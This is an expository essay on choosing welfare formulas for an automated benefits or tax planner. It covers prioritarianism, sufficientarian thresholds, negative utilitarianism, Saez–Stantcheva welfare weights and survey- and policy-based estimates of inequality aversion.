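None of these formulas treats equality as good in itself, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought none of them should. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be an improvement in one way, because it would remove an inequality, even though it wouldn't help any blind person. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, called this the levelling-down objection.

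Larry Temkin, another philosopher, accepts the conclusion. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect but much worse overall, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) answered that getting the overall ranking right isn't enough, because a theory should also be right about what makes outcomes better or worse.

A designer can leave that dispute open but still has to check how the formula ranks outcomes overall. Suppose the town's score is average welfare minus 10 times the Gini coefficient. Policy A has a Gini of 0.381 and scores 4.67 − 3.81 = 0.86. If Ana and Dev both fell to Carl's level of 1, the score would rise to 1, so the system would prefer an outcome that harms two people and helps nobody. Multiplying the average by (1 − Gini) avoids this, because A then scores 2.89 and the equal outcome still scores 1.

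Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compared this to how people high on a mountain struggle to breathe because of the altitude, not because other people are lower down. Likewise, Carl's claim depends on how badly off he is and would be just as strong if Dev didn't exist.

The view doesn't specify how much priority the worse off should get. In Parfit's main example, taken from Thomas Nagel, a parent chooses between a city, where a healthy child has welfare of 20 and a disabled child 10, and a suburb, where they have 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. It also has the higher sum of logarithms, and the power formula favours the city only when α is above about 1.9. Someone who is sure the parent should choose the city is therefore committed to quite a high α if they take the numbers literally, which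 Parfit warned against.

### Two reasons to favour the poor

People often confuse two reasons for giving money to the poor. The first is the factual claim that a dollar does more for them than for richer people. The second is the moral claim, known as the Priority View, that their welfare has priority.

The factual reason alone can justify a great deal of redistribution. Suppose welfare is the square root of income in thousands of dollars. Under policy A, the three incomes are then $1,000, $16,000 and $81,000. A utilitarian rejects B because it takes $65,000 from Dev to give Carl $15,000. But if the town could share out the $98,000 without loss, each person would have about $32,700 and welfare of about 5.7. Total welfare would be 17.1, compared with 14 under A, so the utilitarian would choose complete equality.

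Utilitarians and prioritarians can disagree about how much to give someone who is hard to help. If Carl's disability means he gets less out of each dollar than Ana, a utilitarian may give him less, but a prioritarian may still give him more because he is worse off.

Using both reasons is legitimate, but it is easy to count one of them twice. Suppose the council wants a dollar to count ten times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. The engineer's program already measures welfare by the logarithm of income, which produces exactly that ratio. If the engineer also weights each person's welfare gain by 1 ÷ income, the dollar counts 100 times as much, and the system will take $100 from the richer person to deliver anything over $1 to the poorer one.

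The council's tenfold ratio could also come from both reasons together. If welfare is the square root of income, an extra dollar raises the poorer person's welfare about 3.2 times as much as the richer person's, and setting α = 1 on welfare multiplies that ratio by about 3.2 again. The specification should therefore make clear whether α applies to dollars or to welfare. Answers to survey questions about dollars probably reflect both reasons.

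### What the outcomes leave out

All these formulas depend only on how well off people end up. Anonymity means their results can't depend on whether Dev earned his 9 by working nights, or whether Carl is at 1 because of bad luck or because he gave up a good job. Parfit knew this and assumed that nobody in his examples deserved more or had a prior claim, while Nozick thought justice consisted entirely of such claims.

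Responsibility is the easiest of these ideas to combine with priority for the worse off. *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity* (Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine, 2021) finds that the two conflict, but not if anonymity and the transfer principle apply less widely. A designer could, for example, count a transfer as an improvement only when the gap between two people comes from circumstances they didn't choose.

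Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, went further and dropped the formula. Their planner starts from welfare weights, which can depend on anything society considers relevant. The planner approves a small, revenue-neutral tax reform if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

A planner can account for people's entitlement to their earnings by giving more weight to those who have already paid more tax. Suppose taxes don't affect how much anyone earns. A utilitarian planner would then take all income and share it equally, which Saez and Stantcheva think most people would call unfair. If the weights depend only on tax paid, the planner redistributes nothing. Weights that depend partly on tax paid give results in between, such as a flat marginal rate of 50%.

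To account for personal responsibility, the planner can give no weight to people who are out of work only because benefits exist, and full weight to those who couldn't work anyway. The best benefit level is then lower than a utilitarian would choose, although it should rise in a recession, when fewer people are out of work by choice. An agency can't observe what a particular applicant would have done without benefits, so the planner has to use averages.

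To represent equality of opportunity, Saez and Stantcheva give weight only to people from disadvantaged backgrounds, meaning those whose parents had below-median incomes. About 17% of the highest-earning 0.1% of Americans come from such backgrounds, so the planner still gives top earners some weight. The best top tax rate is then 47%, compared with 57% for a utilitarian. Both rates assume that reported income rises by 0.5% when the share people keep rises by 1%, a response at the higher end of the estimates.

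Equal treatment is the hardest requirement for a welfare formula to meet. Tall people earn more on average, so a utilitarian planner would tax them more than short people on the same income. Saez and Stantcheva prevent this by giving all the weight to whichever group a tax discriminates against, so a height tax is acceptable only if tall people also gain from it. An AI planner with detailed personal data could find many other traits that predict income, so some rule of this kind is important.

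### The price in consistency

This freedom can lead to contradictory comparisons of tax policies. Sher (2024) proved in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that the weights avoid this only if they could have come from a formula that adds up some function of each person's welfare. Weights that depend on taxes paid can't come from such a formula. In a simplified example of tax-dependent weights, Ana's weight is always 1, while Dev's is 2 when he pays $40,000 in tax and 0.5 when he pays $30,000.

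1. Dev is paying $40,000. The planner moves $10 from Ana to Dev and records a gain of 2 × 10 − 10 = 10.
2. It changes the tax schedule so that Dev works less and pays $30,000, with enough extra free time to leave him exactly as well off. Nobody gains or loses.
3. Dev's weight is now 0.5. The planner moves the $10 back to Ana and records a gain of 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.
4. It restores the old schedule, which again leaves everyone as well off as before.

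Ana and Dev are back where they started, yet the planner has recorded two improvements. An optimiser could repeat this loop forever. The example leaves out the change in revenue, but Sher proves that such loops exist even among policies that raise the same revenue.

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method judges only small changes and can't rank two very different tax systems. This limit may be acceptable for an adviser that evaluates one reform at a time, but it is much riskier for an optimiser, which makes thousands of small changes in a row.

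A formula can include some of these values and remain consistent. The weights can depend on traits that taxes don't change, such as family background or a disability from birth, as long as the designer gives up anonymity. The designer can also make equal treatment a fixed limit, such as a ban on using height, and rank the remaining policies with an ordinary formula. Desert and entitlement are harder to include because they depend on what people do and pay under the policy. Sher suggests that taking such values seriously may mean giving up the Pareto condition and accepting a much fairer policy even though it leaves everyone slightly worse off.

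## Giving suffering extra weight

Under a prioritarian formula, Carl's gains count for more than Dev's, but enough small gains for people like Dev can still outweigh them. Some people accept this when Carl is merely poor but not when he is in constant pain. They think relieving suffering matters in itself, not only because it greatly increases welfare.

### Suffering as a loss, a priority or the only goal

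Utilitarians usually treat pain as a loss of welfare like any other. They may still spend heavily on relieving it, since severe pain is a large loss and is sometimes cheap to treat. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, accepts a focus on suffering for this practical reason but rejects giving suffering extra weight in principle.

Karl Popper thought that relieving suffering differed in principle from increasing happiness. He wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", while nothing similar calls on us to make a contented person happier. R. N. Smart named this idea negative utilitarianism in 1958 and objected that it would support destroying the world, because that would end all suffering. Popper replied that he had only meant it as one of several rules of thumb for public policy. His modest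 version suits a benefits system, which is public policy, but an AI system whose only objective was to minimise suffering would be following the version that Smart attacked.

Negative utilitarians disagree about how much more weight to give suffering than happiness. In the weakest version that Ord describes, suffering counts for more. In stricter versions, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond some threshold, or for any suffering, even a pinprick. In the strictest version, happiness doesn't count.

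Sufficientarians give priority to bringing people up to a line that counts as "enough". Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. According to *Enough is too much* (Knight 2021), most of his successors give people below the line absolute priority over people above it. They disagree about whether inequality above the line matters. The line can be well above misery, so sufficientarians may put someone who is short of money but not suffering ahead of everyone who has enough.

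### Formulas for priority below a line

Suppose the town sets the line at a welfare of 4. A person's shortfall is how far their welfare is below the line, so Carl, at 1, has a shortfall of 3, and anyone at 4 or above has none.

The simplest formula is a multiplier, which counts each point below the line several times. With a multiplier of 5, raising Carl from 1 to 2 adds 5 to the score. Knight suggests that sufficientarians adopt a view like this, in which reaching the line matters a great deal but not absolutely.

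A designer can instead subtract a penalty from total welfare:

S = ΣU − λ × Σ(shortfall)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Setting λ = 4 is equivalent to using a multiplier of 5, because each point Carl gains adds 1 to total welfare and removes 4 from the penalty. Squaring each shortfall before adding them is different from using a fixed multiplier, because it gives deeper shortfalls extra weight.

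Strict priority needs two scores. The system compares total shortfalls first, and considers gains above the line only if the shortfalls are equal. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) also describes a simpler version that minimises the total shortfall and ignores everything above the line.

The formulas differ greatly in how many small gains it takes to outweigh one large gain for someone at the bottom. This table compares raising one person from 1 to 2 with raising a number of other people from 8 to 8.1 each.

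| Formula | How many people going from 8 to 8.1 outweigh one person going from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 11 |
| Square roots (α = 0.5) | 24 |
| Multiplier of 5 below the line | 51 |
| Squared shortfall, λ = 1 | 61 |
| Power formula, α = 2 | 325 |
| Strict priority | No number is enough |

With square roots, the large gain is worth √2 − √1 = 0.414 and each small gain is worth √8.1 − √8 = 0.0176. The large gain is therefore worth 23.5 small ones, so small gains to 24 people outweigh it.

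### Whether small gains can outweigh severe suffering

The best-known case for strict priority comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He imagines a worker in a television transmitter room who is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Most people would rescue him no matter how many people were watching.

Knight replies with the example of a proposed airport terminal that would replace a shabby one. Ten million passengers a year would get shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. Most people would allow the project. Knight, following Iwao Hirose, thinks the transmitter case misleads us because we picture one identifiable victim and an anonymous audience. The victims of a tax planner's decisions are mostly statistical, like those in the airport case,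 but this doesn't show that the intuition about the airport is right.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out a more formal argument that some suffering is beyond compensation. It concerns which lives it would be good to add to the world:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. One tortured life must then also be worse than any number of those mildly bad lives. If a million of them were as bad as one tortured life, ten billion million would be as bad as ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts step 1.
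3. However many good lives are added, adding enough mildly bad lives alongside them makes the world worse overall.
4. One tortured life is worse still than those mildly bad lives, so no number of good lives can make up for it.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. One way to avoid it is to reject step 3 and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of mildly bad ones.

Ord's argument counts against step 1. Suppose extreme agony were reduced to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps. If no single step made the pain infinitely less bad, then agony would be only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick, and enough pinpricks would be worse. Anyone who denies this has to say that the badness of pain jumps at some step. The dispute is largely about whether that jump is harder to believe than the claim that enough mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones.

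### How strict priority spends a budget

Strict priority can require large sacrifices for tiny gains, which is a drawback even for people who find it morally attractive. If a treatment that costs the town's whole budget would raise Carl's welfare from 1 to 1.01, the system has to buy it before helping residents above the line. In Knight's version, which has billions of people and a line at 100, strict priority would require halving everyone else's welfare from 200 to 100 to raise one person from 99 to 100.

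Roger Crisp, who defends absolute priority, tries to avoid such cases by applying it only to benefits that aren't trivial. Knight replies that a tiny increase in the size of a benefit would then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing any gain above the line.

Risk makes the problem worse. Suppose a treatment has a one-in-a-million chance of raising Carl by one point. This reduces the expected shortfall by 0.000001, so the treatment ranks above a guaranteed gain of any size for Dev. Almost every policy slightly changes someone's chance of falling below the line, so gains above it would hardly ever affect a decision. Adler and colleagues regard this concern with unlikely hardship as a distinctive feature of the approach, and some people would call it an advantage. But it would leave a planner with very little to spend on ordinary public services.

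Strict priority is also awkward to program. Adler and colleagues prove that no single numerical score can express it if gains above the line are to count at all. For each level of welfare Carl could have below the line, the score needs a separate range of numbers to rank the outcomes for everyone above it. Because welfare can vary continuously, there are more such levels than there are separate ranges on the number line.

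The proof no longer applies if welfare scores are rounded, but the problem remains. If 10,000 residents above the line could each gain at most 6 points, their gains could total 60,000. If the smallest recorded improvement below the line is 0.1, a weight of just over 600,000 per point will always put that improvement first. With that weight, the one-in-a-million treatment for Carl scores 0.6 and beats a guaranteed half-point gain for Dev. Small errors in the lowest welfare scores would also outweigh everything else the system is trying to optimise.

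### Two people on either side of the line

A line can separate people whose lives are almost the same. Suppose it falls between two neighbours, one with a welfare of 3.9 and the other with 4.1. With square roots, a small gain to the first counts about 2.5% more than the same gain to the second. With a multiplier of 5, it counts five times as much, and under strict priority no gain to the second can outweigh it. A slight correction to one person's data could therefore redirect the whole budget.

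The headcount rule, which Chambers and Ye (2023) analyse in *Haves and Have-Nots*, produces a different distortion. Under this rule, the best policy is the one that brings the most people up to the line, so lifting the first neighbour from 3.9 to 4 counts as a success, but lifting Carl from 1 to 3.9 counts for nothing. An agency that reports only the number of people in poverty has the same incentive to help those who are nearly out of it.

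Squaring the shortfall removes the jump. With λ = 1, a small gain has a weight of 7 for Carl, 1.2 for the neighbour at 3.9 and 1 for the neighbour at 4.1. The extra weight shrinks to zero as a person approaches the line, so a small measurement error has only a small effect.

Someone still has to choose the line. Adler and colleagues compare it to a poverty line and prefer a fixed level to a percentage of the median, since a percentage could make a very rich country look poorer than a very poor one. Chambers and Ye let the line require a minimum of several goods at once, so a town could decide that extra cash doesn't make up for Carl having no one to help him out of bed. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find remarkably little in the literature about how to pick the line and propose putting it to a vote.

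Basili and colleagues also see the line mainly as a pass mark. If some residents are below it, the authority needs to act, but it can use another rule to decide how. This seems the safest use of a sharp line in an AI system. The town could have the system report everyone below 4 and then divide the money with a smooth formula.

### Welfare below zero

The power formulas can be undefined for people who suffer severely. Philosophers often set zero at a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, so a life of unrelieved agony falls below it. The square root of −3 is not a real number, and the logarithm is undefined even at zero. Nebel (2021) points out in *Utils and Shmutils* that because the score adds everyone together, a single resident at −3 leaves the town with no score for any policy.

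An error message would at least alert the engineer to the problem. If the engineer gets rid of it by treating every negative number as zero, the system will score −1 and −10 the same. Some powers do work on negative numbers, but the score then rises when it should fall. With α = 2/3, the formula uses cube roots. Two residents at −1 and −8 have cube roots that add up to −3. If the system takes a point from the worse-off resident and gives it to the other, they end up at 0 and −9, and the total rises to −2.08. With α = 3, the score rises when someone falls from −1 to −10.

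One repair is to move the zero down to the lowest welfare level in any available option. Nebel illustrates the problem with this using two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob. The planner can give each of them 1 point of welfare or give Bob 3. If the planner adds the square roots of their welfare, with the zero at their present level, helping both scores 2 and helping only Bob scores 1.73. Adding a third option that would make both of them 100 points worse off lowers the zero by 100. Helping both then scores 20.10 and helping only Bob scores 20.15, so the planner helps only Bob. Someone could therefore change the planner's choice by adding a proposal that nobody wants.

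Adding a fixed amount, such as 10, to every score prevents this manipulation but weakens the priority for the worst off. It also fails for anyone whose score is below −10.

Another repair is to use an exponential function, which works for any number:

S = −Σ e^(−βU)

Here e is about 2.718 and β sets how fast welfare weights fall. The next table applies each repair to the earlier choice between policy A (1, 4 and 9 for Carl, Ana and Dev) and policy B (4 each).

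| Formula | Carl's weight relative to Dev's under A | Choice | How many people going from 8 to 8.1 outweigh one going from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 3.0 | Tie | 24 |
| Square roots after adding 10 | 1.3 | A | 13 |
| Exponential, β = 0.137 | 3.0 | B | 25 |

With exponential weights, two people's relative weights depend on the gap between their welfare levels, so someone at −5 has 2.3 times Carl's weight. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare never changes the ranking, but doubling everyone's number can, unless β is halved. Economists often give this as a reason to prefer power functions. Nebel thinks it is a poor reason, because a formula should apply to amounts of welfare with a unit attached, not to bare numbers. On that view, β has a unit too, and an engineer who changes the welfare scale has to convert β, as one would convert a price per kilogram into a price per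 pound.

If any resident of a town scores below zero, the exponential or the squared shortfall is a better choice than the power formula. Both can still give one extremely low score a very large influence, so the quality of those scores matters.

### Measuring severe pain and misery

The most developed scores below zero come from health economics. EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire, describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public how much healthy life they would give up to avoid a state, then place the answers on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. In the British values that Paul Dolan published in 1997, the worst state scores −0.594. In values for England published in 2018, which used a revised questionnaire and different methods, it scores −0.285. Most respondents had to imagine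 the state they were judging.

Judging on someone else's behalf can be even less reliable. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) reports how two experts scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They nearly agreed about caged laying hens (−8 and −7), but one gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them a −8. People with advanced dementia or severe brain injuries can't fill in a survey either, so a planner would have to rely on similar guesses about them.

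Pain and enjoyment in the same life are also hard to compare. Ord argues that they have no natural common unit, and that the only workable one for a negative utilitarian is how much each adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing. But giving extra weight to suffering measured this way leads to decisions that are worse for everyone. Suppose the pain of physiotherapy would lower Carl's wellbeing by 5 points, and the better life afterwards would raise it by 10. A system that gives pain triple weight scores the treatment at 10 − 15 = −5 and refuses it, although Carl wants it and would be better off.

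This is a strong objection to weighting pain separately, but it doesn't apply to weighting people by how badly off they are overall. If the multiplier applies to Carl's overall welfare, the treatment counts as a gain of at least 5 points. The town should therefore add up the good and bad in each person's life before applying the extra weight.

### The incentive to have fewer people

The most common argument against negative utilitarianism is still Smart's objection that it would approve of destroying the world to end suffering. Knutsson thinks this gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, which would approve of killing everyone if slightly happier beings could take their place. The comparison seems fair, but it doesn't make either theory a safe objective for a machine.

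A planner that minimises shortfalls has a milder form of the same incentive. With the line at 4, a resident at 3 may have a life well worth living, but she adds 1 to the town's total shortfall every year. The total would be lower if she moved away, died early or had never been born. The planner could lower it without violence by cutting support for poor parents or declining to fund lifesaving treatment for poor patients.

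A fixed list of residents, the remedy already suggested for survey averages, handles departures and births, but the designer must also decide how to score people on the list who die. If their later years are left blank, the program will record no shortfall for those years, and a death will count as an improvement. The designer can prevent this by scoring each lost year no higher than it would have scored had the person lived, though this may also lead the system to prolong lives that patients want to end. A firm rule against saving money by shortening lives or discouraging births would be simpler, and people could enforce it without agreeing on what a lost year is worth.

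## Setting the degree of inequality aversion from surveys and past policy

A town that adopts the power formula still has to pick α, and the arguments for giving priority to the worse off don't determine its value. Economists have tried to estimate it by surveying the public and by working out which values of α would explain past government policies.

### Asking people what one more point is worth

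In August 2025, Layard and Oparina put the question to 2,068 UK adults through YouGov. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10, read how the rest of the country answers, and then judged how important it is to raise someone by one point from different starting levels. The researchers fixed the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

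| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

On these figures, a programme that lifts 1,000 people from 2 to 3 scores 100,000, while one with the same cost that lifts 1,500 people from 8 to 9 scores 75,000. The Treasury's WELLBY counts every point equally, so it would favour the second programme.

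The power formula gives a person with welfare U a weight proportional to 1 ÷ U^α. The logarithm of the weight therefore falls in a straight line as the logarithm of welfare rises, and α is the steepness of that line. Layard and Oparina fitted the line to the seven steps that respondents could choose freely. Median regression gives α = 0.48, and mean regression gives 0.62.

That gap is large enough to change the town's choice between policy A, which leaves Carl, Ana and Dev at 1, 4 and 9, and policy B, which leaves all three at 4. The policies tie at α = 0.5.

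| Whose answers set α | α | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of everyone | 0.48 | 11.91 | 11.86 | A |
| Mean of everyone | 0.62 | 13.15 | 13.37 | B |
| Median, keeping answers of zero that the main analysis drops | 0.42 | 11.74 | 11.56 | A |
| Median of people who said the questions made complete sense | 0.61 | 13.01 | 13.21 | B |

Layard and Oparina prefer the median because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. The mean gives more influence to people with extreme views, which some would call a fault and others a way of respecting how strongly people feel. But the median doesn't settle the town's choice either, because its standard error is 0.013 and its 95% range, about 0.45 to 0.51, includes the tie. The regression also places each step at its starting level, as if a move from 3 to 4 happened entirely at 3. Placing each step at its midpoint,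 3.5 in this case, would raise the estimate by about a tenth, to roughly 0.53, and the town would choose B.

About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and α in that group was −0.10. These respondents tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina suspect that 0.48 understates the public's aversion to inequality. They may be right, but a convinced utilitarian would answer the same way. Dropping the confused respondents would also tilt the sample towards graduates, since people with more education found the questions clearer.

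Other features of the survey probably pushed α up. Respondents read in the introduction that people who score 4 or less are often considered to be in distress or misery. The dial also stopped at 100, so nobody could give a higher step a larger rating than the lowest one.

The estimate also varies with who responds. It was 0.57 among people whose own life satisfaction was 3 or 4, but 0.14 among those at 10. It was 0.55 for adults under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 and over. People in households with at least £60,000 a year were more averse to inequality (0.54) than those in households with less than £20,000 (0.44), so self-interest doesn't explain all the differences between groups.

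### Why gambles give higher numbers

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) had 300 UK adults make choices instead of rating steps. Participants read descriptions of five lives, which had median ratings of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. In the best life, the person loves their job and sees plenty of family and friends. In the worst, the person is physically unable to work and always lonely.

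Acting as policymakers, participants then compared two policies. One gave everybody the same life, while the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. Participants knew that the policy would affect them but not which group they would be in. The risk of the worse life started at one in two and fell in stages, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted it.

The risk at which someone accepts a gamble shows how heavily they weigh losses. A person who is undecided when the risk is one in five counts the loss four times as much as the gain, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The median ratio was 4 for gambles about society in which no outcome was death, and 2.2 for gambles about the participant's own life. Overall, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society, and the strength of their aversion had no measurable connection with their politics.

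If each two-point gain is worth a quarter of the one before, and moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then moving them from 4 to 6 is worth 25, from 6 to 8 about 6, and from 8 to 10 less than 2. Layard and Oparina compared this last figure with the one from their own survey, which is above 50. Other ways of combining the participants' answers raise the gambling figure to between 7 and 13. To match this whole range of gambling figures, α in the power formula would have to be between about 1.8 and 3.5, and policy B would win easily.

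Some of this difference comes from the method. There was no option between one in two and one in five, so the analysis assigns a ratio of 2.2 to anyone who refuses the first risk and accepts the second, even if they would have accepted 49 in 100. People also tend to treat tiny risks as bigger than they are. To test how much this could matter, Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual spread, whose mean is 7.45. Their four estimates were 0.46 to 1.76 points below the mean, but only 0.30 to 0.74 points below it after a standard correction for exaggerated risks.

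Whether to apply the correction is partly a moral question. A planner should allow for the mistake if people refuse small risks because they misjudge them, but the correction would override one of their values if they refuse because they think nobody should be sacrificed for other people's comfort. Some participants wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk of death for others, and a planner that applied this literally would find it hard to approve any new road.

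Research on income shows a similar split. According to Layard and Oparina, α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give some of it to a poorer one. It is between 1 and over 3 when they ask people to choose between a society that is richer on average and one that is more equal. If one household has four times the income of another, answers to the transfer questions usually imply that an extra dollar for the poorer household counts at most twice as much as one for the richer household. Answers to the society questions imply that it counts from 4 to more than 64 times as much.

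Question wording therefore matters more than most differences between respondents. The transfer question is probably the better guide for a system that moves money between households, because it describes what the system will do.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implies

Past policy decisions involve real money, unlike hypothetical survey questions. But a government may put a group first because that group gains most or because it thinks the group's gains matter more. Suppose the town ranks Ana above Carl for a grant that would raise her welfare by 3 points and his by 1. That ranking is consistent with any weight on Ana's gains greater than a third of the weight on Carl's, so the town could rank her first and still give more weight to Carl's.

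Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two reasons. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of about $20 a month. Officials ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score. The method works like this:

1. Estimate how much each kind of household gains. PROGRESA began in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and reached another 186 only in 2000, so the researchers could compare them. On average, the payments raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced illness among young children, but hardly changed school attendance. Indigenous households' consumption rose by more than other households'.
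2. Write the value of paying a household as its welfare weight multiplied by the value of its gains. The value of the gains includes a fixed amount for receiving the money at all.
3. Find the weights that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. One ranked pair reveals very little, but thousands of them narrow the range considerably.

The last step works only if some traits affect how much a household gains but not how much weight officials give to its gains. Björkegren and colleagues assume this about the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household. If officials cared about that mix, for example because they wanted to favour older women, the estimated weights could be wrong.

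Being indigenous raised a household's priority about as much as having five extra members. But indigenous households also gained more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight on them was 17.4% lower than on other households. With equal weights on all households, indigenous households would have ranked even higher.

The estimated weight on indigenous households changes from negative to positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if they use only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. The claim that larger gains explain much of these households' priority is therefore safer than the claim that officials valued them less.

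The other weights are more informative for a designer. Doubling a household's income lowered its weight by about 12%, beyond what the logarithms already allow for money being worth less to richer people. Effects on health and schooling made up less than 1% of the payments' implied value, although the programme's documents emphasised both. Björkegren and colleagues call this kind of check a value audit, and it should bring the gap between the documents and the ranking to officials' attention.

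Officials probably never chose these weights. They had sorted households into poor and not poor by income per person, then used a statistical method to predict that classification from traits such as housing, occupation and language. After the government revised the score in 2003, indigenous households had a weight about 6% higher than others, and doubling a household's income lowered its weight by only 5%. A system trained on the 1999 ranking would have learned different values from one trained on the 2003 ranking.

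### What a tax schedule implies

The same reasoning applies to taxes. In the earlier example, a government implied a weight of about 1.33 on low earners by leaving a tax rate alone. *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (Isaak and Jessen, 2023) repeats this calculation for every percentile of the income distribution by simulating how people would change their work if each percentile received another 100 euros. The method assumes that the existing tax system is already the best one for whatever values lie behind it.

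Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, used all US income tax returns for 2012. He estimates that a tax cut worth $1 to top earners costs the government about $0.65, because they earn more in response and pay tax on the extra income. Giving another $1 to low earners through the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. The implied weight on the poorest is therefore about 1.77 times the weight on the richest (1.15 ÷ 0.65).

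This difference is small. If the richest had 50 times the income of the poorest, the difference would correspond to an α of about 0.15 on income, whereas a logarithmic function of income would give the poorest 50 times the weight of the richest.

Hendren also suggests a use for these weights that doesn't require endorsing them. They measure the cost of redistributing money through the tax system. If a new programme would take $2 from the rich for every $1 it gave to the poor, the government could do better by changing the tax schedule, which would deliver the same $1 for about $1.77. People who disagree about inequality can accept this test, provided that the legislature would actually change the schedule.

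Treating the weights as society's values is much harder. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) examined the years from 1979 to 2010 and found that tax rates on high earners after the 1986 reform were far lower than standard economic analysis recommends. They suggest this could be because tax policy doesn't reflect what the public wants, because the public thinks taxes discourage earning much more strongly than economists think, or because the public cares more about gains to the rich than economists assume.

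The tax schedule alone can't show which explanation is right. For example, a top marginal rate of 42.5% fits a weight of 0.72 on top earners if their reported income rises by 0.25% when the share they keep rises by 1%. If it rises by 0.9% instead, the same rate fits a weight of about zero.

The implied values also change over time. Using weights from after the 1986 reform, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimate that the inequality of income growth between 1980 and 2010 cancelled out 4.3% of the benefit of that growth. With weights from before the reform, the loss is three times as large. They also cite research on France in 1995 that found negative weights on high earners unless taxes have little effect on how much people work. A government with negative weights would give up money just to make the rich poorer. It is more likely that French policymakers or the researchers misjudged the effects of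 the taxes than that French voters wanted this.

### The weights governments publish

Governments occasionally publish their own weights. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book calculated a household's weight by dividing median income by the household's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. A pound for a household on half the median income therefore counted as about £2.46, and a pound for one on twice the median as about 41p. The February 2026 edition still allows officials to give lower incomes more weight, but only in the separate distributional analysis.

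The American equivalent is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. A November 2023 revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of distributional effects and contains no income weights.

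This table shows how much more a dollar counts for one household than for another with four times its income:

| Source of the number | α on income | Relative weight of the poorer household |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys about transfers between people | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 2 |
| Surveys comparing whole societies | 1 to 3 | 4 to 64 |
| UK Green Book, 2022 edition | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 version (revoked) | 1.4 | 7.0 |
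| US Circular A-4, 2003 version | 0 | 1 |

The official exponents come mainly from evidence that extra money adds less to people's well-being as they get richer. They don't include any moral priority for the worse off, so a designer shouldn't use 1.3 as the α for life satisfaction. Official weights can also change when the government does. An American system built around the 2023 version would have needed a new objective after about fifteen months.

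### Whether these values should bind a system

A value isn't right just because most people hold it. In a society with a caste system, a careful survey or analysis of past budgets would probably produce weights that favor people of higher castes. Anyone who wants an AI system to follow surveys or past policy therefore needs a further reason.

The most plausible reason to use public opinion is that it gives the choice of α more authority. Layard and Oparina write that the right degree of inequality aversion is an ethical question with no scientific answer. If so, no expert can claim to have discovered it, and people who disagree with a benefits system's α have a stronger complaint if an economist picked it than if it reflects what their fellow citizens think. This is a good reason to give public opinion a large role, but answering a survey isn't the same as deciding policy. Layard and Oparina's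 respondents answered hypothetical questions, and nobody told them that their answers would set anyone's benefits.

Experts can check whether a set of answers is consistent and work out what a given α would do to real households, which few people could do while answering a survey. But an economist can't infer what Dev owes Carl from how taxpayers respond to a tax. Lockwood and Weinzierl acknowledge that economists take a strong moral position when they make their usual assumption that policy should maximise the sum of people's wellbeing.

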